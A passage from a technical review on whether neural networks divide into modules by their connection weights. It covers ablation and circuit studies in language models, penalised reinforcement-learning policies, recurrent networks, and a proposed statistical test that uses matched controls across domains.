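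In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, setting 90 of roughly 1.2 million neurons to zero reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to 0, while doing the same to 90 random neurons hardly changed them. In most of the models, keystone neurons made up less than 0.2 per cent of all neurons. When the researchers repeated the search with new prompts, they found largely the same neurons, with an average overlap between sets of 74 to 97 per cent depending on the model.

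A model that scores 0 has probably stopped giving usable answers, but it may not have lost all its knowledge. Even random guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right on MMLU, one of the benchmarks, because it is multiple choice. Qwen3-8B also fell to 0 on every benchmark, yet it could still predict ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity on web text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. In the smaller Llama and Gemma models, perplexity rose enough to show that even basic language ability had collapsed.

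These results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues, because attribution patching would tend to miss keystone neurons. Ji and colleagues found that keystone neurons have large activations that vary little across tokens and prompts. Their activations should therefore differ little between two versions of a problem, so their attribution would be low however much the model depends on them. Each domain could have its own specialised neurons and still depend on the same small set of shared ones.

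The shared neurons also do more than supply a constant signal. When Ji and colleagues replaced the keystone neurons' activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their averages, all four scores again fell to 0. If the model were divided into separate modules, whichever module contained these neurons would appear to be responsible for every ability.

### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Ablation shows which neurons a task is sensitive to, but not which parts of the model are enough to do it. To find those parts, Hanna and colleagues looked for a circuit for each task, a small set of connections that can do the task while the rest of the model behaves as if it had received an alternative input. They ranked the connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers with a more accurate form of attribution patching, then added connections until the circuit recovered at least 85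 per cent of the model's performance.

They compared five "formal" tasks, which test grammar and the forms and categories of words, with five "functional" tasks, such as remembering which box contains an apple or naming the capital of France. The five models had 2 to 8 billion parameters. On average, a circuit contained 0.7 to 3.0 per cent of a model's connections, depending on the task.

Formal tasks, which test grammar, overlapped only slightly more with each other (median 0.15) than with functional tasks, which test reasoning (median 0.11). This is evidence against a single language network in these models.

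A second measure gave a clearer division. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and calculated

F = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

where the corrupted score is what the model gets when the alternative input replaces the original everywhere. F is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the corrupted one. The median was 0.11 when one formal task's circuit ran another formal task, and 0.14 for two functional tasks. Between formal and functional tasks, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Grouping the tasks by these scores separated the formal ones from the rest. But even within a group, a typical circuit recovered less than 15 per cent of the performance on another task, so these circuits are far from interchangeable.

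Every circuit included every feed-forward layer. This is consistent with the finding of Han and colleagues, since two tasks can use different neurons inside the same layer. Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from single coordinates of what each component writes to the residual stream, which they call neurons. These circuits overlapped little for all tasks and showed no sign of a shared formal region. They were much larger, closer in size to the circuits made of whole components, which included about a quarter of the model on average. Doing a task with only part of a model seems to require far more than its top 0.1 per cent of neurons.

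Much of the disagreement about overlap may come from how many units each study selected. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5 per cent of neurons, they found overlaps of 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them, close to the 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found for formal tasks. The match could be a coincidence, because the studies selected different kinds and numbers of units. The choice of language tasks is a less likely explanation for the disagreement, since both studies include subject–verb agreement, plurals of invented words, and word categories. Model size could also explain it, and running Han and colleagues' analysis on the smaller models would test this.

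### Separate neurons and separate wiring

None of these studies measured whether neurons used for the same ability have strong weights between them, and they may not. For example, two neurons that help with arithmetic could both read from the same attention head and write directly to the output, with a virtual weight near zero between them.

Groups of neurons for different abilities may need strong connections to each other. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains were mostly in the middle and later layers, but language neurons also appeared in the early layers. They suggest that the early neurons process sentence structure and the later ones use the result for reasoning. If so, language neurons must pass a lot of information to reasoning neurons. Strong direct weights between these two groups would raise the n-cut of a division by domain.

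The selected neurons are also too few to determine the n-cut of a whole model. Even if the 46 lists had no neurons in common, they would cover only 4.6 per cent of the network, so the n-cut would depend almost entirely on how the other neurons connect.

A researcher could still test the selected neurons by comparing the virtual weights between neurons for the same domain with those between neurons for different domains. Both groups should cover the same pairs of layers, because typical weights may differ between early and late layers. The comparison would also need to account for near-copies, because neurons that push the model towards the same answer may write to the residual stream in similar directions and would then have similar weights to every later neuron.

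## Reinforcement-learning policies, recurrent networks and other families

Neurons in a small policy or a recurrent network connect to each other directly, so researchers can read the edges of the weight graph from the weights. This should make these networks the easiest ones outside image classification to test the wiring claim on. However, the most detailed study of policies changed their training to produce modules.

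### Policies with a price on long connections

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle trained policies for three tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In the key task, the agent has to reach the correct one of two keys on a 4 by 4 grid. In the obstacle task, it has to reach a goal on a grid of the same size while avoiding three moving obstacles. A 3D version of the obstacle task uses a 3 by 3 by 2 grid. Each policy has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, takes in the positions of objects relative to the agent, and chooses a direction to move. The agent earns 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so its average return is its success rate.

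The researchers gave every neuron a position, as if the network were a drawing with one row per layer. During training, each weight w added a cost proportional to

log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

where d is the distance between the two neurons it joins. The distance runs from 1, for neurons directly in line, to √2, for neurons at opposite ends of neighbouring rows. A weight of 1 costs nearly eight times as much at the longest distance as at the shortest. The training program also took the ten most strongly connected neurons in each layer at regular intervals and swapped their positions with others wherever that lowered the cost. Swapping positions doesn't change what the policy computes, but it makes important connections shorter and therefore cheaper to keep. Finally, the researchers removed the smallest weights and trained the policies further without the penalty.

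As the penalty grew stronger, the policies split into modules for movement along different axes, with two modules on the flat grids and three in the 3D task. In the obstacle tasks, strong penalties separated the modules completely. In the key task, both modules kept using the input that identifies the target key, however strong the penalty. Choosing a move along either axis requires that input, so no successful policy could have split completely.

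A policy for the video game Pong, where the paddle moves along one axis, formed a single module. The number of modules matched the number of movement axes in every game. This fits Filan and colleagues' suggestion that independent subtasks produce clusters, but only for policies whose training encouraged fewer connections.

### Why Louvain fails on layered networks

To find modules automatically, the researchers started from the Louvain algorithm, which tries to maximise Q:

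Q = (1/2m) × the sum of (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) over all neurons i and j in the same group

Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of i's edges, and m is the total strength of all edges. The strength expected by chance between i and j is therefore kᵢkⱼ/2m. The sum counts each pair in both orders and includes each neuron paired with itself. In the four-neuron network from earlier, where a–c and b–d have weights of 0.9 and the other two weights are 0.1, every k is 1 and m is 2. Each group has 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 of actual weight, against 4 × 0.25 = 1 expected by chance. The two groups together exceed chance by 1.6, and dividing by 2m = 4 gives a Q of 0.4.

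Louvain starts with every neuron in its own group and moves neurons one at a time to whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most. When no move raises Q, it treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. It is fast, and unlike spectral clustering, it doesn't need the number of groups in advance.

The chance level assumes that any two neurons could be connected, but neurons in these policies connect only to the next layer. A module that runs through many layers contains many pairs that can't connect, and each of them lowers its score. Suppose a network consists of two separate chains of six neurons, with one neuron from each chain in every layer and all weights equal. Dividing it into the two chains gives a Q of 0.5, but cutting both chains in half gives 0.55, so Louvain would favor splitting two isolated modules. Inputs cause another problem because one input often feeds many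 hidden neurons, and Louvain tends to put them all in a group that covers only the first layer of weights.

The repaired algorithm first groups the neurons without the inputs, then assigns each input to the group it connects to most strongly. It then merges neighbouring groups for as long as merging raises the sum of two scores. The first score is isolation, the share of a group's connection weight that stays within the group, averaged over groups. The second is the adjusted Rand index between these groups and the groups that the Louvain algorithm finds in a graph of correlated activations.

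Merging raised average isolation from 0.72 to 0.89 and the average adjusted Rand index from 0.31 to 0.65 across the three tasks and eight penalty strengths. These are gains of 16.8 and 33.7 percentage points, not relative increases, although the paper reports them as per cent. Leaving out the inputs at the start raised isolation by another 2.4 percentage points but lowered the adjusted Rand index by 1.6.

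We should expect such gains, because the algorithm merges groups in order to raise these two scores. Merging also improves isolation almost automatically, since the weights between two groups become internal once the groups are combined. Because the algorithm uses activations to choose the modules, the modules' agreement with activation groups is no longer independent evidence that structure matches function.

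### What happened when modules were disabled

Changing the modules directly was a better test. The researchers disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50, then ran 10,000 episodes. The table shows the results for three policies.

| Policy | Axis of the disabled module | Moves along that axis before (%) | Moves along that axis after (%) | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
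| 3D obstacles | Forward–backward | 36.1 | 6.3 | 77 | 40 |
| 3D obstacles | Left–right | 42.6 | 6.2 | 77 | 45 |
| 3D obstacles | Up–down | 21.3 | 6.0 | 77 | 53 |
| Key, strong penalty | Up–down | 51.0 | 2.4 | 94 | 35 |
| Key, strong penalty | Left–right | 49.0 | 3.0 | 94 | 39 |
| Key, weak penalty | Up–down | 50.1 | 4.8 | 99 | 40 |
| Key, weak penalty | Left–right | 49.9 | 28.0 | 99 | 16 |

Disabling a module clearly suppresses movement along its axis. But each module includes the outputs for moves along that axis, and setting every parameter to −50 would probably suppress those outputs whatever the hidden neurons did. The researchers report no comparison with random groups of the same size.

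They also conclude that the remaining modules can still make good decisions, because a smaller share of actions in the obstacle tasks ended in failure. But when they disabled the forward–backward module, the share of episodes that ended in failure rose from 23 to 60 per cent. The share of actions that did so fell from about 9 to 2 per cent because episodes became longer. The figures imply that the average episode grew from fewer than 3 actions to about 25, and most of the extra actions achieved nothing.

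In two of the three policies, reversing the sign of a module's parameters did more damage than disabling the module. In the 3D task, average success fell to 21 per cent with reversed modules, compared with 46 per cent with disabled ones, because the agent moved the wrong way instead of avoiding one axis. In the weakly penalised policy, reversal did less damage, leaving success at 57 per cent for the up–down module and 49 per cent for the left–right one.

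Of the three policies, the weakly penalised one was trained most like an ordinary network, and its left–right module was the least specific. After that module was disabled, the policy still made more than half of its left–right moves, yet disabling it reduced overall success more than disabling any other module in the table.

### Policies trained without the penalty

Only the unpenalised policies are evidence of what ordinary training produces, and the paper reports little about them. Their modules were significantly less isolated than those of any penalised policy. Only 2.8 per cent of their weights were smaller than 1 per cent of the largest weight in the same layer, so almost every possible connection was in use. The researchers did not disable modules in these policies or compare them with shuffled controls.

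Ordinary policies may still cluster better than chance despite their low isolation. The pruned MNIST perceptrons had two-thirds of their weight between groups, yet they clustered better than all their shuffled controls. The policies haven't been compared with shuffled controls, though this would take very little computation with only 64 hidden neurons.

At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the policies had 89 to 96.5 per cent fewer parameters than unpenalised ones. Returns fell by 11.4 per cent in the obstacle task, 12.5 per cent in its 3D version and 0.8 per cent in the key task. Much of the isolation may come from removing connections rather than from making them short. The researchers found that distance and swapping added less to isolation as the penalty grew, and suggest that a strong enough penalty isolates pathways wherever the neurons are placed. Distance did improve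 the match between weight groups and activation groups.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, also found more specialisation in networks trained with a sparsity penalty. They trained feed-forward networks to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same two numbers. For each formula, they kept the weights that affected it most, up to about a quarter of the total, and disabled the rest. With a strong L1 penalty, these subnetworks did nearly as well as the full network on their own formula and worse on the others. Without a penalty, they only partly preserved performance on their own formula. A score for how concentrated each weight's influence was on a single formula was 0.88 in the last block of hidden weights with a strong penalty and 0.28 without one. An L2 penalty, which is closer to the weight decay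 used in language models, produced less specialisation than L1.

### Networks that learn the same thing twice

Csordás and colleagues studied networks whose training did not encourage modularity. They froze a trained network's weights, then used examples of a single function to train a mask that selects which weights to keep. This training slightly penalizes each kept weight, so the mask drops weights that the function doesn't need. Removing only the weights the mask keeps shows whether other functions also depend on them.

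They used this method on feed-forward networks and on LSTMs, a recurrent design with gates that control what the network stores. One task was to add or multiply two numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. The two operations used partly separate weights, with more sharing near the inputs and outputs than in the middle. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if it had used all of addition's weights, the shared weights would have been only about 26 per cent of those used by either operation, so low overlap alone is weak evidence here that the operations are separate.

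A second task was to add two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. A programmer would write one addition function and use it twice. The table shows the effect of removing the weights needed for one of the sums.

| Network | Weights removed | First sum right (%) | Second sum right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | For the first sum | 20 | 94 |
| Feed-forward | For the second sum | 92 | 21 |
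| LSTM | For the first sum | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM | For the second sum | 99 | 2 |
| LSTM, one sum at a time | For the first sum | 4 | 96 |
| LSTM, one sum at a time | For the second sum | 99 | 3 |

Guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time. The LSTMs had therefore learned addition twice, in two nearly independent sets of weights, even when they received one pair at a time and could have used the same weights for both pairs.

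This separation is much cleaner than any that ablation has shown in language models, but it isn't the kind that interpretability researchers hope for, because someone who understood the first adder would still have to study the second. A network like this might well have a low n-cut, since its two halves share neither inputs nor outputs. However, the masks select weights rather than neurons, and Csordás and colleagues point out that two functions can use separate weights but the same neurons. In that case, a graph with neurons as nodes would understate the separation.

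The same lack of reuse appeared in a language task. The researchers trained an LSTM and a transformer to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves, then learned weight masks on restricted sets of commands. In one set, "jump" appeared only by itself, while other commands appeared in combinations. The full networks had learned the combinations with "jump", but the masked networks did much worse on them. Some weights were evidently specific to particular combinations rather than part of a general rule for "twice".

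### One network, many tasks

Recurrent networks can also reuse what they learn. Much of the evidence comes from networks trained on sets of short tasks from animal neuroscience, such as responding in the direction of a signal, responding in the opposite direction, or judging which of two signals is stronger. The original experiment trained each network on 20 tasks and found groups of neurons that were active in the same tasks. These groups served sets of related tasks that needed the same process, although Han and colleagues describe each group as active during only one task.

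Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, examined dynamical motifs, which are recurring patterns in how a network's activity changes over time, in networks trained on 15 tasks. For example, a network can remember a direction with a ring of stable states, one for each direction. Its activity settles at one point on the ring and stays there after the signal disappears. In a network trained on two tasks, responding towards a remembered signal and responding away from it, the activity took a different path for each task while the signal was present, then settled on the same ring.

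Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times larger, without noise, and these still shared motifs, so limited space doesn't explain the sharing. When neurons could only have positive activations, clusters of neurons implemented the motifs, and lesioning a cluster damaged particular computations.

The arrangement of inputs and outputs is a likely reason why these networks reused a memory while the LSTMs duplicated an adder. Every task in the battery uses the same inputs and outputs, whereas each pair of numbers the LSTMs added had its own. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. The comparison isn't exact, because one study measured weights and the other measured patterns of activity.

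### Modules that mix across neurons

Whether neurons form groups depends heavily on the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its activation. In the original 20-task experiment, this choice affected the number of groups more than L1 penalties did. Networks with functions with no upper limit usually formed many groups, while those with functions that level off, such as tanh, usually formed only two, the fewest the clustering algorithm allowed.

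Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that the tanh networks also have modules, but not ones made of separate neurons. For example, if one task depends on a signal s and another on a signal t, and two neurons carry s + t and s − t, then both neurons matter for both tasks. But half the sum of their activations is s and half the difference is t, so a researcher can remove s while leaving t intact.

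They trained networks on 11 of the cognitive tasks and searched for such combinations with three increasingly flexible methods. The first could only sort neurons into sets, the second could rotate the space of activations, and the third could also stretch it within limits. They then removed the part belonging to each task and scored how selectively the removal damaged that task. In a network whose activation function has no upper limit, neurons chosen by their responses scored 0.59, and rotation raised this to 0.73. In a tanh network, neurons chosen the same way scored 0.00, and the best set the search found scored 0.08. Rotation raised the score to 0.37, and the most flexible method raised it to 0.47.

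The main results cover a single pair of tasks, responding opposite to a signal and comparing two signals, chosen because the two share no computation. Related tasks would be a harder test. The search for the separation also used the right answers for both tasks, although Saha and colleagues tested the separation on new data. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* gives some idea of what happens with more similar tasks. In that study, 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice used largely the same combinations of neurons for four of them, and a nearly separate set for the fifth, which presented options in sequence and so required memory.

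If modules in tanh networks lie along mixtures of neurons, a tester who uses neurons as nodes could find no clusters and wrongly conclude that there are no modules. Superposition causes the same problem in language models.

### Are these groups wired together?

The most relevant evidence weighs against the wiring claim. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) write in *Growing Brains* that ordinary recurrent networks trained on such tasks can have groups of neurons with similar activity, but that, unlike in brains, strong connections aren't concentrated within those groups. When they penalized long connections during training, neurons with similar activity also became strongly connected to each other. Policies also needed a penalty to develop clear modules. These experiments are not quite the 2021 test, because a network could have clusters in its weights that don't match its activity groups.

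Competition between working modules may keep them from showing up as clusters. In one network from the 20-task experiment, two groups of neurons handled different types of signal. Each group excited itself and strongly inhibited the other, which helped the network ignore the irrelevant signal. Because the weight graph discards signs, this inhibition would count as a strong link between the groups and raise the n-cut of the division that best describes what the network does.

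Recordings of a recurrent network's undisturbed activity may not reveal how its neurons affect one another. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) describes two tiny recurrent networks that produce exactly the same activity from the same starting point. Disturbing neuron y has a lasting effect on neuron x in one network but not in the other.

Anyone running the 2021 test on a recurrent network must also decide how to treat neurons' connections to themselves. Driscoll and colleagues' networks, for example, began training with recurrent connections only from each neuron to itself. A self-connection always stays within its group. If self-connections made up a fifth of every neuron's total strength and the rest of the weight were spread evenly, 12 equal groups would score about 8.8 instead of 11. Shuffling would move most of those weights elsewhere,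 so the trained network would seem more clusterable than its shuffled controls because of how training started. Leaving self-connections out of both the trained and shuffled graphs avoids this.

### Families without evidence here

None of these studies covers larger policies trained without a penalty, such as those that play video games from screen images or control robots, nor do they cover speech, protein, graph or image-generating models. Tests of these models may exist outside the studies covered here.

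Building a weight graph for many of these networks would raise familiar problems. Speech and protein models are often transformers, so their feed-forward neurons interact through a residual stream. A graph network applies the same weights to every node of its input, so its weight graph could have one node per channel, as for a convolutional network. Image-generating diffusion models run the same weights many times, gradually removing noise from a picture. One weight graph would cover every step, but a group of neurons might matter only at the start or the end, so the removal test would need separate results for different steps.

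## A test that could settle the question

The studies so far differ in architecture, graph and training method as well as domain. If a language model divides less cleanly into modules than an image classifier, the cause could be the text or the residual stream. Researchers could distinguish between these causes by training the same design on images, text and control tasks.

### One design in three domains

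A transformer with six layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons would be small enough to measure many times. It can take image patches, text tokens or an agent's past observations as input. Only the first and last matrices have to differ between domains, so the graph should leave them out. With ReLU, unlike GELU, the tester can rescale every neuron to a standard size before measuring without changing the network's output.

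The training method should match too, because dropout and weight penalties had large effects on the image classifiers. This is hard to arrange for a policy that learns from reward. Learning to copy recorded actions is closer to learning to predict labels or words, so the main comparison should use policies trained this way. Policies trained by reward could form a fourth group.

The test requires training ten copies of the network in each of three domains, thirty in total, each with its own starting weights and data order. Image transformers are essential, even though the question is about other domains, because the 2021 networks were all perceptrons or convolutional networks. If image transformers don't cluster either, a negative result for text may be due more to the transformer architecture than to text.

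A laboratory that can't train thirty networks could start with public ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten copies of each of five small language models, nine newly trained and one original. The copies of each size differ only in their starting weights and in how the training program ordered and packed the text, but they agreed only moderately on multiple-choice questions, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

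*A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (Falk, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) provides 250 image models, but 240 of them were fine-tuned from the other ten. The average distance between a fine-tuned model's weights and its parent's is 325, compared with 2,753 between parents. Treating all 250 as independent would therefore mostly mean counting the same ten networks repeatedly.

| Public networks | Domain | Independent runs | Caution |
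|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | Text | 10 at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters | Two runs at the largest size are outliers |
| GPT-2 reruns | Text | 5 small, 5 medium | One medium run has a known fault |
| MultiBERTs | Text | 25 | Only 5 runs have copies saved during training |
| Vision transformers | Images | 7 trained with labels, 3 without | The other 240 models descend from these 10 |

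*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) drops the faulty GPT-2 seed at both sizes, leaving four runs of each. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses two more families of language models, DataDecide and Delphi, whose members differ only in their random seed. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) lists nine collections of image networks, some of which also vary only the seed. Researchers can use these suites to test text and images separately, but the suites don't provide one matched design across domains, and none of those in the table contains policies.

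### Several graphs, chosen in advance

A transformer has no single correct weight graph, so the result depends on which one the tester picks. The best solution is to choose several reasonable graphs before seeing any scores, and to accept a positive result only if all of them produce it.

Three graphs would cover the main disputes. A full graph would join feed-forward neurons by the absolute values of their virtual weights. A strong-edge graph would keep only pairs of neurons whose output and input vectors align far more closely than chance predicts. In the smallest GPT-2, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* counts 140,927 pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, where chance predicts 14, so this cut-off removes almost all chance alignments. A narrower residual stream would need a higher cut-off. The third graph would add attention heads, using coupling coefficients.

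If a positive result requires all three graphs to pass at the 5 per cent level, the chance of a false positive is at most 5 per cent. If the tester could report whichever graph passed, that chance could rise to about 14 per cent. Reporting whichever number of groups gave a positive result could also raise it. Twelve groups would match the 2021 work, and other numbers should serve only as checks.

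The graphs should also produce similar groups, since each could divide the network cleanly but into unrelated groups. The adjusted Rand index can measure the similarity, but the tester shouldn't expect a perfect score, because the Louvain algorithm can divide even the same graph differently from run to run. When it divided one graph of GPT-2's attention heads from ten random seeds, the first division's agreement with the other nine averaged 0.84 and fell as low as 0.67.

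All three graphs use neurons as nodes, so superposition could hide modules in all of them. A fourth graph could instead use learned features as nodes, since these also read from the residual stream and write to it. If the features clustered and the neurons didn't, superposition would be the likely reason.

### Controls that keep connection strengths

Each trained network needs an untrained copy, ordinary per-layer shuffles and stricter controls that preserve every neuron's incoming and outgoing strength.

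The choice of control can greatly change the result. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) used maps of human brain connections as the fixed part of a recurrent network and compared their performance with that of rewired copies. In 200 adult brains, the placement of the weights, as opposed to which regions were connected, accounted for 28 to 75 per cent of the apparent advantage, depending on the control. One popular method for preserving connection strengths achieved a correlation of only 0.88 between the original and rewired strengths, compared with 0.9998 for simulated annealing.

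Annealing would suit neural networks as well. The program first shuffles the edges between each pair of layers, then calculates

E = the sum over all neurons of (incoming strength − original)² + (outgoing strength − original)²

It swaps two edge weights at a time and keeps swaps that lower E. Early on, it also keeps some that raise E, to avoid getting stuck. The control ends up with exactly the same weights as the trained graph and almost the same strengths. The proposed transformer has about 16 million edges between neurons, compared with 623 million in the smallest GPT-2, which makes the swapping much more practical.

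*Constrained Randomisation of Weighted Networks* (2012) describes a faster procedure for graphs in which every possible edge exists. The procedure preserves strengths but changes the weights, so a difference in n-cut could come from the new weights. The main control in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a study of an insect larva's brain, preserves each neuron's outgoing strength but not its incoming strength, and this test needs both.

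Annealed controls also have a flaw, because rearranging finished edges can produce a graph that no transformer could have. Neuroscientists face a similar problem. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) points out that their standard control contains many more long connections than a real brain, which has limited space and energy. The tester can partly correct for the flaw in transformers by making annealed controls for the untrained copies too, and subtracting any gap that appears before training. This correction is inexact because training may also squeeze the neurons' vectors into fewer directions.

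The tester should confirm that the untrained copies really are untrained. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that the public files labelled as step 0 of Pythia-2.8B contain the final weights.

### Why more shuffles can't replace more networks

With 50 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, which is low enough for one test at the 5 per cent level but not for many. If a tester clusters the connections around each of 80 layers separately, about four layers would pass by chance at that level. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing 5 per cent by 80, which gives 0.000625, or 1/1,600. The smallest p-value with n shuffles is 1/(n + 1), so each layer needs at least 1,599 shuffles, or 127,920 in total. With 1,599 shuffles, a layer passes only if it scores lower than every control, but with 9,999 it can still pass if up to five controls score as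 low or lower.

Hod and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. For k out of 80 layers to pass, the kth smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 × k/80. With only 50 shuffles, either at least 32 layers pass or none do. Testing the whole network once avoids this problem, so the layer tests should be secondary.

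More shuffles give a more precise comparison between one network and its own controls, but they can't show whether another training run would give the same result. The clusters might have come from an unusual set of starting weights, which no number of shuffles of that network would reveal.

Each trained network should therefore count as one observation. The tester first finds the share of connection weight that leaves its group (n-cut/k) in the network and in 100 annealed controls. The gap is the controls' average minus the network's own share, after the correction for the untrained copy. If ten networks have an average gap of 1.5 percentage points and a standard deviation of 1, the 95 per cent confidence interval is

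1.5 ± 2.26 × 1/√10, or about 0.8 to 2.2 points

With four networks, the same average and spread give an interval from −0.1 to 3.1. A single network, which is all there is for each ImageNet classifier, gives no interval. A test with ten networks would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gap as large as the standard deviation between runs.

Small samples can mislead even when each measurement is careful. The first five adult brains that Bertamini and colleagues tested had an average advantage of 1.78 standard deviations over one control, but the average across 200 brains was 0.98.

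The tester also needs a rule for training runs that go wrong. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias had sudden jumps in their training loss and ended with unusual accuracy. Reporting the results with and without such runs is safer than retraining the networks after seeing their scores. Filan and colleagues retrained networks in this way when the n-cut was close to zero.

The thirty proposed networks and their untrained copies would need 36,000 controls, with 100 shuffled and 100 annealed for each of each network's three graphs. If each control took ten seconds to make and cluster, they would take about 100 hours on one machine.

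### Removing the groups

The next step is to remove the groups of neurons that were identified from the weights and see which abilities suffer. Groups chosen by activation would not settle the question, because they could have clear functions whether or not their neurons are wired together.

The tester should divide the tasks of each kind into two halves, using the first to find which kind of task each group's removal harms most and the second to check whether the same kind is harmed most on new examples. Using the same tasks for both steps would make almost any group seem specialised, because one kind of task is always harmed most. For language, the kinds could be grammar, arithmetic and reasoning about people, each in several formats. For a policy, they could be different decisions in recorded situations.

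The comparison sets should contain random neurons from the same layers, with similar total connection strengths. Testing 12 groups with a Bonferroni correction requires at least 239 random sets per group. At least two ways of replacing the activations should give the same result.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* provides a useful example for this step. In the smallest GPT-2, removing the whole community of heads that contains the five known induction heads destroyed 94.7 per cent of the model's copying ability. Removing only those five heads destroyed 60.8 per cent, and removing matched random sets of heads destroyed a median of 1.9 per cent. The community, which was identified from the weights, therefore included other heads that mattered for copying.

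The same experiment worked less well on other models. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing the community abolished copying, but removing random heads destroyed 97.1 per cent of it, so we can learn almost nothing about the community from the result. In Pythia-2.8B, the community was so large that 222 of the 443 heads in each layer-matched random set had to come from the community itself. A tester should check that the network still works after random removals of the same size, and exclude any group that fills more than half of a layer. The GPT-2 experiment also tested only the community whose function was known in advance, whereas a fair test would cover every group and report all the results.

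### What each outcome would show

A clustering algorithm returns groups whether or not a network divides better than its controls. The removal test can therefore be run in both cases, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Divides better than controls? | Groups have separate functions? | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The weights alone reveal working modules in this domain. |
| Yes | No | Training groups the connections, but the groups don't match the abilities tested. They may be sets of near-copies. |
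| No | Yes | The weights contain information about function, but n-cut misses it, perhaps because the modules exchange a lot of information. |
| No | No | There is no sign of modules made of neurons. This is a clear negative only if the test could have found them. |

For a clear negative, the whole confidence interval should lie below the smallest gap that matters, on all three graphs. A non-significant result is not enough, because a small or noisy experiment can miss real modules. One percentage point is a reasonable limit, though a matter of judgement. Three of the six ImageNet classifiers had gaps of about half a point or less, too small to be much help in understanding a network in pieces. If ten networks had an average gap of 0.2 points and a standard deviation of 0.6, the interval would run from −0.2 to 0.6 and the result would be negative. With the same average and standard deviation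 but only four networks, it would run from −0.8 to 1.2 and the question would remain open.

The tester also has to show that the method can find modules in a transformer. One way is to plant some in an untrained copy. The tester chooses twelve random groups of neurons, gives each group its own direction in the residual stream, and adds a little of that direction to its neurons' input and output vectors. If the test misses planted groups that are strong enough to matter, the graph is too noisy to support a negative result.

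The networks must have learned their tasks, since perceptrons that couldn't learn their random labels didn't cluster either. The removal test must also show that no group is more specialised than the random sets it is compared with, after correction, and it must cover enough tasks to detect a difference of useful size. Liu's narrow null result for rare tokens falls well short of this standard.

Even a clear negative result would apply only to neurons in networks of roughly the size tested. Larger models might divide more cleanly, and a tester could use the five sizes of PolyPythias to check whether the gap grows with size. The two smallest sizes may be poor evidence, though, because small models in the suite lost accuracy late in training.
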